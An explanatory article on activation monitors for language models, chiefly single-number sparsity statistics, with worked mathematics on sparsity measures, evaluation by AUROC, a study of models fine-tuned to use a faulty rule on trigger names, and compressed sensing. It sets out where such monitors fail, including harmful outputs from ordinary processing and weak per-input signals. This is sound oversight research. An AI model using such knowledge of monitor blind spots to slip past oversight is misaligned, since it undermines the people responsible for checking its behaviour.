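# Monitoring language models with sparsity and other activation statistics

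## What an activation monitor measures and why it might work

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. An activation monitor is a program that reads some of the intermediate numbers while the model runs and raises an alarm when they depart from their usual pattern.

Activation monitors are attractive because nobody has to interpret the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes the aim as flagging a model that acts for abnormal reasons, even when no one can adequately describe those reasons. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection and usually trace it to a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The monitors that need the least computation reduce each list of activations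 to a single number. One candidate is sparsity, the degree to which a few entries account for most of the list's total magnitude. Whether such a crude number can reveal anything depends first on how the model produces its activations.

### From text to activation vectors

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers, the models considered here, as a series of additions to a running total called the residual stream. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token, and this vector starts a separate residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes something from the current stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream's value at one layer and one position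 is an activation vector, written h. It has d coordinates, where d is in the hundreds for small models and can be in the tens of thousands for large ones.

A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it adds to the stream a weighted mixture of vectors from that position and earlier ones, so the vector above a pronoun can come to hold information about the noun that the pronoun stands for. The MLP works on each position alone (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the incoming vector and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by that number. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates.

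In most current designs a normalisation layer rescales the stream before each part receives it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, give the formula for a simple version, RMSNorm, which divides every coordinate by the root mean square of them all:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = α · hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here α is a constant that the model learns. With α = 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13). As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) shows, there is another normalisation layer just before the step that converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. That step uses the last hidden state, which is the vector at the final layer and the final input token. Because of the normalisation, multiplying the last hidden state by ten doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

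This is a good reason to prefer scale-free statistics, which stay the same when every coordinate grows by the same factor. The overall magnitude they ignore has no effect on the prediction. The argument is weaker in the middle layers, where the size of the stream determines the relative effect of the next layer's addition.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers work with features, which are properties of the input such as "mentions a dog", because most coordinates of h do not stand for one recognisable thing. They suppose that a model represents each feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. There seem to be many more features than coordinates, so the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks, including one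 that was given five features to store in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when features were active most of the time, but it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three directions at 120 degrees to one another, such as (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. If only green is active, h = (−0.5, 0.87). The features can be read back by taking the dot product of h with each direction, which gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and replacing the negative values with zero. The result, (0, 1, 0), is correct. But if all three colours are equally active, the directions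 cancel, h is (0, 0), and no method can distinguish this input from one with no colour. So superposition works as long as few features are active at once.

In the example, only one of the three features was active, yet h had no zeros. Features can thus be sparse when coordinates are not, and a ratio computed directly on h measures the sparsity of the coordinates.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the features. It is a small network with a hidden layer much wider than h. It computes z = ReLU(Uh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then reconstructs h from z as ĥ = Dz + c. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to bring ĥ close to h, while a penalty on the size of z keeps most of its entries at zero. Each column of D then serves as a candidate feature direction. In some of the models examined in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur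 and colleagues, 2026), h has about 4,096 coordinates and z about 16,384 entries, of which roughly 100 are active on an average input.

The resulting dictionary is an estimate. Engineers choose its width, so the width is weak evidence of how many features the model has. The penalty on z also has side effects. Shi and colleagues describe one in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One SAE entry responded to words beginning with S but stayed at zero on "short", because a more specific entry already covered that word. A monitor that relied on the general entry would unintentionally miss "short".

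### Three things people call an anomaly

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the standard definition of an anomaly, an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. For an activation monitor, that concept comes from a reference set of inputs that someone has decided to treat as normal, so what counts as an anomaly depends on the choice of set. For example, a request for Finnish poetry is anomalous if the reference set is a year of English tax questions, but not if it is a sample of everything people type into a chatbot.

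*Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) quotes another definition, in which an outlier is an observation so deviant that one suspects it "was generated by a different mechanism". This is closer to what safety researchers want to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines the target as output that arises from internal mechanisms absent from a trusted set of examples. However, a monitor measures activations and can't observe mechanisms directly. Even an SAE identifies only which features are active, not which mechanism activated them, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out. An unusual input, an unusual computation and a harmful output can each occur without the other two, but they are easy to conflate when only activations are measured.

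Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built test data that separates the first two. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. Their reference set held only easy questions with four of the Alice names. The design builds on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which also restricted the reference set to easy questions, because in practice people may have trustworthy data only for easy cases.

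Suppose the model gets a hard question with an Alice name that isn't in the reference set. Only the input is unusual, in both its difficulty and its name. The model uses the same method it used on the easy questions and, if all goes well, answers correctly.

If the same question contains a Bob name instead, the model switches to the faulty rule, which gives the right answer on some questions. In those cases the computation is unusual although the output is correct, and the input is hardly more unusual than before, since the reference set contains neither name. This does not fully separate unusual computation from unusual input, because a detector might respond to traces of the kind of name in the activations, whichever rule the model applies. Johnston and colleagues introduced many names for this reason. With a single Alice and a single Bob, detection had been easier on most of their datasets,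 apparently because the name alone was enough to identify the anomalous inputs.

A model can produce a harmful output through ordinary processing. Suppose the reference set consists of routine questions about medicines, and the model states a dangerous dose for one drug using the same sort of recall that gives correct doses for the others. Both the question and the processing are normal. *Failure by Interference* (2025) may describe a milder case. It attributes language models' errors in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. If the faulty mechanisms are part of the model's everyday processing, an anomaly detector would have nothing unusual to detect when these errors occur.

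### Kinds of monitor and how to score them

An activation statistic is a fixed formula applied to h, such as the sum of the absolute values of h's entries divided by h's Euclidean length. The monitor compares the result with the statistic's values on the reference set. A trained probe is a small classifier fitted to activations using labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. An output monitor uses the model's text, or the probabilities the model gave to each token, rather than h.

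Some unsupervised detectors fall between the statistic and the probe. Like the statistic, they learn only from normal examples, but they model the whole activation vector or its SAE features. The detectors of Chen and colleagues are of this kind, as are most of those that Johnston and colleagues tried. The reason to train without labels is that labels tie a probe to the harms its makers already knew about, while new attacks keep appearing.

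Every monitor assigns each input a score, and researchers evaluate the scores in two main ways. The AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of anomalous inputs the monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag a chosen share of normal ones, commonly 5 per cent. For example, two monitors might each rank ten inputs, five normal and five anomalous, from 1 (least suspicious) to 10.

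| | Ranks of normal inputs | Ranks of anomalous inputs | AUROC | Caught with no false alarm | Caught with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 0.88 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Monitor B | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.88 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Each monitor ranks the anomalous input higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of an anomalous and a normal input, so their AUROCs are equal. A is better if an operator can tolerate one false alarm among the five normal inputs, a rate of 20 per cent, but B is better if the operator can tolerate none, because it then catches twice as many anomalous inputs as A. The two measures also differed in practice. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking of their detectors was less consistent across models by detection rate at 5 per cent false alarms than by AUROC.

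One of the richer unsupervised detectors measured how far activations lay from the reference set. On Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, its average AUROC for picking out the Bob questions was 0.79 when the faulty rule and correct reasoning gave different answers, and 0.83 when they gave the same answer. The detector was therefore no worse at picking out Bob questions when nothing was wrong with the output. An operator who cared only about wrong answers would have to count those detections as false alarms.

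### The argument in four premises

The case for using a sparsity ratio, or any other single activation statistic, as an alarm needs all of the following to be true:

1. The number means the same thing across contexts, so that one threshold serves for short prompts and long ones, for prose and for code.
2. Unusual processing moves the number.
3. The number moves far enough to show in a single input, and not merely in an average over thousands.
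4. Dangerous processing is unusual, and most harmless processing is not.

A constant meaning for the sparsity ratio is doubtful, because the architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream no special role. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour identical but change its coordinates, and so in general its sparsity ratio. Elhage and colleagues found in 2023 that some coordinates nevertheless stand out in real models. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values at least some of the time. If features lay in random directions, each would instead spread over all the coordinates, and the entries of h would follow a bell curve. They tentatively attributed the difference to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights during training. A later LessWrong post,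 *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the special coordinates disappear when a simpler algorithm, SGD, replaces Adam. The coordinates seem to matter because of a side effect of training, which does not guarantee that a ratio computed on them will mean the same thing in every context.

There is stronger evidence that a model's processing can change such a statistic. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured coordinate sparsity itself, as the degree to which the last hidden state is concentrated on its largest coordinates. The concentration rose with harder mathematics problems, more answer options, longer contexts, and contexts that contradicted what the model had learned. But the trend appears across whole datasets, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be obvious in individual samples. This limits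 its use in an alarm, which has to classify one input at a time, because two datasets can differ reliably in their averages even when their values overlap almost completely.

The same finding counts against the idea that dangerous requests stand out. A competition mathematics problem is harmless but changes the activation statistic. Benign shift, meaning harmless input of a kind missing from the reference set, may also change it, whereas ordinary recall of a dangerous dose need not. False alarms are a bigger problem when dangerous requests are rare. If a service handles 100,000 requests a day, ten of them dangerous, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of the normal ones produces about 5,000 false alarms. Even if the monitor flags all ten dangerous requests, someone still has to find them among the false alarms.

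## How to measure the sparsity of a vector

Dozens of formulas measure the sparsity of a vector. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) examines fifteen of them. None of the fifteen depends on the order or signs of the coordinates, but they weight large and small coordinates differently, so which of two vectors is sparser can depend on the formula. Anyone building a monitor has to choose a formula before setting a threshold.

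### Counts and ratios

The simplest measure is the number of nonzero coordinates, ‖h‖₀. It suits the output of a sparse autoencoder, where ReLU sets most entries to exactly zero. It is unsuitable for h itself because each coordinate of h is a sum of many contributions and is almost never exactly zero, so the count equals d for nearly every input.

One could instead count the coordinates whose absolute value exceeds a fixed threshold, but this count depends on the vector's length. With a threshold of 2, the vector (4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) has a count of one. Tripling it gives (12, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0), which has a count of five. Tripling doesn't change the proportions or, if the vector is a last hidden state, the predicted probabilities. A monitor that used this count would not distinguish a longer vector from a less concentrated one. The threshold could grow with the vector, for example as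 a multiple of its root mean square, but the count would still depend on the multiple.

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, require a sparsity metric to be scale-free and continuous, so that a tiny change in the activations can't change the metric much. The count of nonzeros is scale-free but not continuous, since a coordinate of 0.000001 counts as much as one of 10. This is a problem even for features. When Deng and colleagues made synthetic vectors from a known number of active features and then decomposed them, the number of nonzero coefficients overestimated the true number. Dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one gave a better estimate, which stayed close to the true number up to about 20 active features and levelled off beyond that.

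The sparsity ratio also avoids counting. It divides the sum of the absolute values by the Euclidean length:

‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₂ = (|h₁| + … + |h_d|) / √(h₁² + … + h_d²)

Multiplying h by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio does not change. The ratio ranges from 1, for a vector with one nonzero coordinate, to √d, for a vector whose coordinates all have the same absolute value.

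The square of the ratio is the effective count, ‖h‖₁² / ‖h‖₂², which runs from 1 to d. If m coordinates are equal in size and the rest are zero, the effective count is exactly m. *DeepHoyer* (Yang, Wen and Li, 2019) calls it Hoyer-Square and uses it as a smooth substitute for the number of nonzeros when training networks to have fewer weights. The paper's formula for its slope shows that a small increase in |hᵢ| raises the effective count if |hᵢ| is below ‖h‖₂² / ‖h‖₁ and lowers it if |hᵢ| is above. For (4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) this threshold is 20/8 = 2.5, so the vector becomes sparser if the 4 grows slightly and less sparse if any other coordinate does.

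Hoyer sparsity puts the ratio on a scale from 0 to 1 and reverses its direction, so that higher means sparser:

Hoyer(h) = (√d − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂) / (√d − 1)

*Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) introduced the formula to control how sparse the components were when splitting images into components. On one set of face photographs, a required sparseness of 0.5 gave components that covered the whole face, while 0.75 gave separate local parts. For vectors with the same number of entries, the ratio, the effective count and Hoyer sparsity always rank vectors in the same order of sparsity, because each can be computed from either of the others.

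### Shares of the energy

Other measures begin with the share of the sum of squares that each coordinate holds:

pᵢ = hᵢ² / (h₁² + … + h_d²)

Signal-processing researchers call the sum of squares the energy of the vector. The coordinates' shares of the energy add up to 1 and do not change when h is multiplied by a constant, so every measure computed from them is scale-free. The simplest is top-k energy, which is the total share of the largest k per cent of coordinates. Jin and colleagues used it as their main measure of the last hidden state, usually with k at 5 or 10. The choice of k matters because top-k energy does not depend on how the energy is distributed within the top group or the remainder.

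The entropy-based effective rank uses all the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Roy and Vetterli introduced effective rank for matrices, computing the shares from the matrix's singular values. The name still causes confusion because the term is used for both a single activation vector and a matrix of many. The matrix version estimates how many directions the vectors occupy as a group, while the single-vector version, the only one that matters here, estimates how many coordinates a vector is spread across.

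The participation ratio, 1 / Σ pᵢ², is a similar count. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based rank. Both equal K when K shares are equal and the rest are zero.

All these counts belong to one family, which ecologists and statisticians know as Hill numbers:

N_s = (Σ pᵢˢ)^(1/(1−s))

The formula gives the number of nonzeros when s = 0, the effective count when s = 1/2 (because the square root of pᵢ is |hᵢ| / ‖h‖₂), and the participation ratio when s = 2. As s approaches 1, it approaches the entropy-based rank. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021), which applies the family to singular values, notes that a smaller s gives more weight to small values. The effective count therefore responds more to small coordinates than the participation ratio does.

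Kurtosis is a standard measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. Computed across the coordinates of h, without first subtracting their mean, it is

kurtosis = d · Σ hᵢ⁴ / (Σ hᵢ²)²

This equals d divided by the participation ratio, so for a fixed d the two carry the same information. Hurley and Rickard leave out the factor d.

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. It uses shares of the sum of absolute values instead of shares of the energy. With the absolute values sorted from smallest, a₁, to largest, a_d,

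Gini(h) = 1 − 2 Σ (a_k / ‖h‖₁) · (d − k + ½) / d

The formula can be shown as a graph of the fraction of the total in the smallest 10 per cent of coordinates, the smallest 20 per cent and so on. If all coordinates are equal, the graph is a straight diagonal line. The Gini index is twice the area between this diagonal and the vector's actual curve. Like the ratio, the Gini index is scale-free, but it requires sorting the coordinates, whereas the ratio needs only two sums.

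### Two vectors with the same effective count

Let u = (4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and v = (3, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The absolute values add up to 8 in both. The squares add up to 16 + 4 = 20 in u and to 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20 in v. Both therefore have a sparsity ratio of 8/√20 = 1.79, an effective count of 64/20 = 3.2 and a Hoyer sparsity of (2.83 − 1.79) / 1.83 = 0.57. The other measures give different values for u and v.

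| Measure | u | v | Sparser vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero coordinates | 5 | 4 | v |
| Effective count | 3.2 | 3.2 | equal |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.57 | 0.57 | equal |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 2.2 | 2.8 | u |
| Participation ratio | 1.5 | 2.4 | u |
| Kurtosis | 5.2 | 3.3 | u |
| Energy in the largest coordinate | 80% | 45% | u |
| Energy in the two largest coordinates | 85% | 90% | v |
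| Gini index | 0.56 | 0.63 | v |

Even top-k energy ranks the two vectors differently depending on k. It rates u as more concentrated when k = 1, because u has the higher single peak, but rates v as more concentrated when k = 2, because v has more energy in its top two coordinates. No fact about the vectors determines which kind of concentration is the real one. A monitor based on the sparsity ratio would give u and v the same score, even if the change from one to the other were exactly what its designers wanted to detect.

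The measures differ widely when one coordinate dominates. Suppose h has 4,096 coordinates, one of which holds 95 per cent of the energy, and the rest are small independent Gaussian values. The participation ratio is 1.1 and the entropy-based rank is 1.8, so both correctly indicate a single dominant coordinate. The effective count is about 154, because the 4,095 small values still have a large sum. This case matters because language models often have massive activations, which are coordinates hundreds or thousands of times the typical size.

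In *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026) regard this behaviour as a fault. They point out that a vector with 95 per cent of its energy in one entry can have a Hoyer sparsity of only about 0.7. A vector with ten entries has this sparsity if the other nine share the remaining energy equally. In factor analysis, which explains many observed variables by a few hidden ones, small entries are mostly a nuisance. They generalise Hoyer's formula to other pairs of norms and recommend ‖h‖₂/‖h‖₄, whose fourth power is the participation ratio.

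For activations, the same sensitivity to small coordinates may be an advantage. In superposition, a feature can be spread thinly over many coordinates, so the small ones aren't necessarily noise. A participation ratio of 1.1 would barely change if the values of the 4,095 small coordinates were completely redistributed, but the effective count could change considerably. The better measure depends on whether the processing that the monitor should catch affects the largest coordinate or the rest, which can't be determined from the formulas.

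*A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses Hoyer's measure because it is scale-free, but says that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. This is a fair criticism if sparsity means having many zeros, because a vector can have a high Hoyer value without containing any. Vectors in the residual stream normally contain no zeros.

### The six properties

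Hurley and Rickard list six properties that a measure of sparsity should have. Four come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on inequality of wealth, published in 1920, which explains some of the names. With higher values meaning sparser, and applied to absolute values, they are:

- Robin Hood: taking some magnitude from a larger coordinate and giving it to a smaller one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
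- Scaling: multiplying every coordinate by the same positive constant changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every coordinate lowers sparsity, unless all were equal already.
- Cloning: joining a vector to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once a coordinate is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
- Babies: adding a coordinate of zero raises sparsity.

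Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index satisfied all six properties. Hoyer sparsity failed only Cloning. Kurtosis, in the version without the factor d, satisfied Scaling, Rising Tide and Bill Gates. The number of zeros satisfied Scaling and Babies, and the number of coordinates below a fixed threshold satisfied only Babies. Other fields have since adopted the properties. In engineering, *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (2022) uses the same six to assess statistics for monitoring machines.

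Hoyer sparsity fails to stay the same when a vector is cloned, or joined to a copy of itself. The vector (1, 0) has one nonzero coordinate out of two, and its Hoyer sparsity is 1. Its clone (1, 0, 1, 0) has the same fraction of nonzero coordinates, but its Hoyer sparsity is 0.59. This happens because the formula always gives 1 for a vector with a single nonzero coordinate, whatever the vector's length.

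Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, remove the problem by dividing the ratio by √d and giving up the fixed maximum. One case of their index is

1 − ‖h‖₁ / (√d · ‖h‖₂)

This gives 0.29 for both (1, 0) and its clone, and Diao and colleagues prove that it has all six properties. The Gini index is therefore not the only possible measure with all six, though it was the only one among the fifteen candidates. The new index equals 1 − √(effective count / d), so dividing the effective count by d is enough to fix it. With thousands of coordinates, the new index and Hoyer sparsity are almost equal.

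Two entries in Hurley and Rickard's table appear to be wrong. The table lists the inverse of the sparsity ratio, ‖h‖₂/‖h‖₁, as failing Rising Tide, but it lists Hoyer sparsity as passing, and the two always rank vectors of equal length in the same order. Their own test case also contradicts the entry. Adding 0.5 to each coordinate of (1, 3, 5) raises the sparsity ratio from 1.52 to 1.57, so sparsity falls, as Rising Tide requires. The table also lists the entropy measure as failing Scaling, which can't be right for the formula printed beside it, because that formula divides by the sum of squares.

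The measures also disagree on the Robin Hood property. Moving 1 from the 3 to the first zero in (6, 3, 0, 0) gives (6, 2, 1, 0). Hoyer sparsity falls from 0.66 to 0.59 and the Gini index from 0.58 to 0.53, as the property requires. But the energy share of the largest coordinate rises from 80 to 88 per cent, the participation ratio falls from 1.47 to 1.28, and the entropy-based rank falls from 1.65 to 1.54, all of which indicate a sparser vector. This happens because the transfer lowers the total energy from 45 to 41, so the unchanged 6 holds a larger share. The participation ratio and the entropy-based rank would both have the property if it were defined by transfers of energy instead of magnitude.

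This is little reason to reject them for monitoring. After RMSNorm, the next part of the model receives a larger value from the dominant coordinate, 1.87 instead of 1.79, so energy is a reasonable quantity to use for a vector that is about to be normalised.

The properties also give little reason to prefer either of the two leading candidates, the Gini index and Hoyer sparsity. A monitor at one layer of one model always receives vectors of the same length, so Cloning and Babies, which compare vectors of different lengths, don't apply. Hurley and Rickard conclude that both measures satisfy every criterion when the number of coefficients is fixed. Normalisation by length matters when comparing models of different widths, or when comparing h with the much longer output of an SAE.

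### The values for a random vector

The natural null, or baseline in which nothing of interest is going on, is a vector whose coordinates are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. Such a vector is pure noise, yet its Hoyer sparsity is about 0.2, which sounds slightly sparse. The largest tenth of its coordinates by magnitude also holds about 44 per cent of the energy, which sounds like strong concentration.

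All the measures are scale-free, so we can set the standard deviation to 1. Let z be one draw from this distribution. When d is large, averages over the coordinates are close to averages over the distribution, and the following facts are enough to derive the values.

The average of |z| is √(2/π) = 0.798, and the average of z² is 1. The sum of absolute values is therefore about 0.798d, and the Euclidean length is about √d. Their ratio is 0.798√d, and its square gives an effective count of (2/π)d = 0.64d. Substituting the ratio into Hoyer's formula gives 0.202√d / (√d − 1), which is 0.210 for d = 768, 0.205 for d = 4,096, and approaches 0.202 as d grows.

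For top-k energy, let q be the fraction of coordinates in the top group and t the absolute value that a draw exceeds with probability q. Integrating z² over both tails of the bell curve gives their share of the energy:

q + 2t·φ(t), where φ(t) = exp(−t²/2) / √(2π)

For the top 5 per cent, t is 1.96 and φ(t) is 0.0584, so the share is 0.05 + 0.229 = 0.28. For the top 10 per cent, t is 1.645 and the share is 0.44.

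The logarithm of the entropy-based rank is ln d minus the average of z² ln z². That average is 2 − γ − ln 2 = 0.73, where γ = 0.577 is Euler's constant, so the rank is d·exp(−0.73) = 0.48d. The average of z⁴ is 3, so the kurtosis is 3 and the participation ratio is d/3.

The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve. Calculating the measures for it in the same way shows how much they change when the coordinates are moderately more concentrated.

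| Measure | Gaussian coordinates | Laplace coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Effective count | 0.64d | 0.50d |
| Hoyer sparsity, large d | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Top-5% energy | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Top-10% energy | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 0.48d | 0.32d |
| Participation ratio | 0.33d | 0.17d |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 6 |
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The Gaussian column shows that a random vector has an effective rank of 0.48d, so this value is not evidence that a model leaves half of its coordinates unused. Values of different measures also can't be compared directly, because the same random vector is 64, 48 or 33 per cent "full" depending on the formula.

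When d is large, a random rotation brings the effective count of any fixed vector close to the null value of 0.64d, whether it was 5 or 0.9d before. The distance from the null therefore measures how closely h lines up with the coordinate axes, not how many features are active.

Deng and colleagues made this kind of comparison for features by decomposing the token vectors of several small language models and plotting their sparsity scores beside the score for Gaussian data. All the models' vectors were much sparser than the Gaussian data. The scores alone could not have shown this, because the decomposition method would have produced a score for random data too.

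Papers on activation sparsity often report differences between conditions, which are hard to interpret without the starting level. Jin and colleagues found that Hoyer sparsity rose by about 0.04 when a context contradicted what a model had learned. Such a rise would lower the effective count by 10 per cent (from 0.64d to 0.57d) if Hoyer sparsity started at the Gaussian value, but by 19 per cent (from 0.16d to 0.13d) if it started at 0.6.

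Using two values of k helps show which coordinates gained energy. In the same comparison, top-5% energy rose by about 0.06 and top-10% energy by about 0.05. Unless this difference is due to rounding, the coordinates ranked between the top 5% and the top 10% lost a little of their share, and the whole increase was in the top 5%.

Judging smaller differences requires a second baseline, which is how much sparsity normally varies between inputs. In *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, Zhang, Li and Li (2026) added prefixes such as "You are a Math Expert." to prompts for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Hoyer sparsity in the early and middle layers typically fell by 0.005 to 0.015. For independent Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the standard deviation of Hoyer sparsity is about 0.003, so a shift of 0.01 would stand out from that noise. But ordinary prompts are not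 random draws from one distribution, and their Hoyer sparsity may vary by much more than 0.003. Measuring that variation requires a reference set of real inputs.

A value above the null can also come from permanent differences in scale between coordinates rather than from unusual processing. If every coordinate is Gaussian, but half have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half a standard deviation of 3, the effective count is 0.51d for every input, close to the Laplace value. Elhage and colleagues found such permanent differences in real models, so an alarm has to correct for them before a high value can be attributed to the input.

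## What compressed sensing contributes

Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that studies how to reconstruct a long vector from a few measurements, assuming that most of its entries are zero. Activation monitors can use it to estimate the effective count of a vector without storing the whole vector. It also helps explain why a sparsity ratio computed on h may give no information about how many features are active.

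### Recovering a sparse vector

Let x be a vector with N entries, of which k are nonzero, in unknown positions. A measurement is the dot product of x with a known vector. Taking n measurements gives y = Ax, where the rows of A are the known vectors. If n is smaller than N, infinitely many vectors fit the measurements. Compressed sensing chooses the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which standard optimisation software can find quickly. If the entries of A are random and n is at least a small multiple of k log(N/k), the chosen vector is very probably x.

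In the example of three colours stored in two dimensions, suppose h = (−0.5, 0.87), the direction for green. The three directions add up to zero, so every combination of the form (t, 1 + t, t) for red, green and blue produces this h. The sum of absolute values is 2|t| + |1 + t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the method returns green alone. The method fails when red and green are both active with one unit each. Then h = (0.5, 0.87), and the method returns minus one unit of blue, which produces the same h with a sum of 1 instead of 2.

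The logarithm comes from counting the ways to choose k positions out of N. There are roughly (N/k)ᵏ, ignoring a factor that depends only on k, and identifying one of them takes information proportional to the logarithm of that number, k log(N/k). The number of measurements needed therefore nearly doubles when k doubles but rises only slightly when N does.

### The need to know the sparsity first

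The required number of measurements depends on k, which is usually unknown. With too few measurements the reconstruction fails, and any beyond the required number are wasted effort. Reconstructing x and counting its nonzero entries is not a reliable way to find k. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) points out that reconstruction methods often take a sparsity level as an input and impose it on their answer. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for example, selects one entry per step and typically runs for as many steps as the value of k the user supplies, so its answer has that many nonzero entries.

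Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data in which 11 features were active on average. An SAE set to use 11 features learned the true ones exactly. At 5, every learned feature mixed several true ones, and at 18, some learned features were wrong but many were still correct. The number of features active in an SAE therefore depends partly on a setting its engineers chose.

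Lopes avoids the circularity by estimating the effective count, ‖x‖₁²/‖x‖₂², directly from random measurements, without reconstructing x or assuming that it is sparse. The method relies on two probability distributions. If the entries of a measurement vector are independent Gaussian draws, its dot product with x is also Gaussian, with a spread proportional to ‖x‖₂. If they are draws from a Cauchy distribution, which has a similar shape but much heavier tails, the dot product is also Cauchy, with a spread proportional to ‖x‖₁. The steps are:

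1. Take the dot products of x with several hundred vectors of standard Cauchy draws. The median of their absolute values estimates ‖x‖₁. (An average would not work, because the Cauchy distribution has no mean.)
2. Take the dot products of x with several hundred vectors of standard Gaussian draws. The average of their squares estimates ‖x‖₂².
3. Square the first estimate and divide by the second.

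For the vector (4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), the median would be close to 8 and the average square close to 20, so the estimated effective count would be close to the correct value of 8²/20 = 3.2.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of measurements and their noise, but not on the length of x. In the simulations, Lopes used 500 measurements of each kind on vectors with 10,000 entries, all nonzero, and effective counts of 823, 58 and 11. Lopes then set the number of measurements for reconstruction at 2s·ln(N/s), where s is the estimated effective count and N is the length of the vector. This came to 4,108, 590 and 150 measurements, and the reconstructions closely resembled the originals. The number of nonzero entries could not have guided this choice, because it was 10,000 in every case. *Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2015) extends the method to a family of effective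 counts, including close approximations to the number of nonzeros.

### When a small sketch helps a monitor

A monitor that has h in memory does not need this estimator, because it can compute both norms exactly in one pass over the coordinates and log them as two numbers.

The estimator is also imprecise relative to the changes it would need to detect. Lopes's formulas imply a typical error of about 15 per cent in the effective count with 500 noise-free measurements of each kind. With 2,048 of each, the error is still about 8 per cent, and in a model with 4,096 coordinates that is as many numbers as h itself contains. The rise in sparsity that Jin and colleagues found for contradictory contexts amounts to a change of 10 to 19 per cent, depending on the starting level. Such a change would be hard to detect in a single input from a sketch (a short list of random measurements kept in place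 of the vector) unless the sketch were about as long as the vector.

Sketches are more useful when nobody knows in advance what to ask. Measurements are linear, so subtracting one vector's sketch from another's gives the sketch of their difference, provided both used the same A. An investigator could later use logged sketches to estimate how far an activation moved between two layers, or how concentrated the change was. Estimating concentration requires Cauchy measurements, which a log made for other purposes is unlikely to contain.

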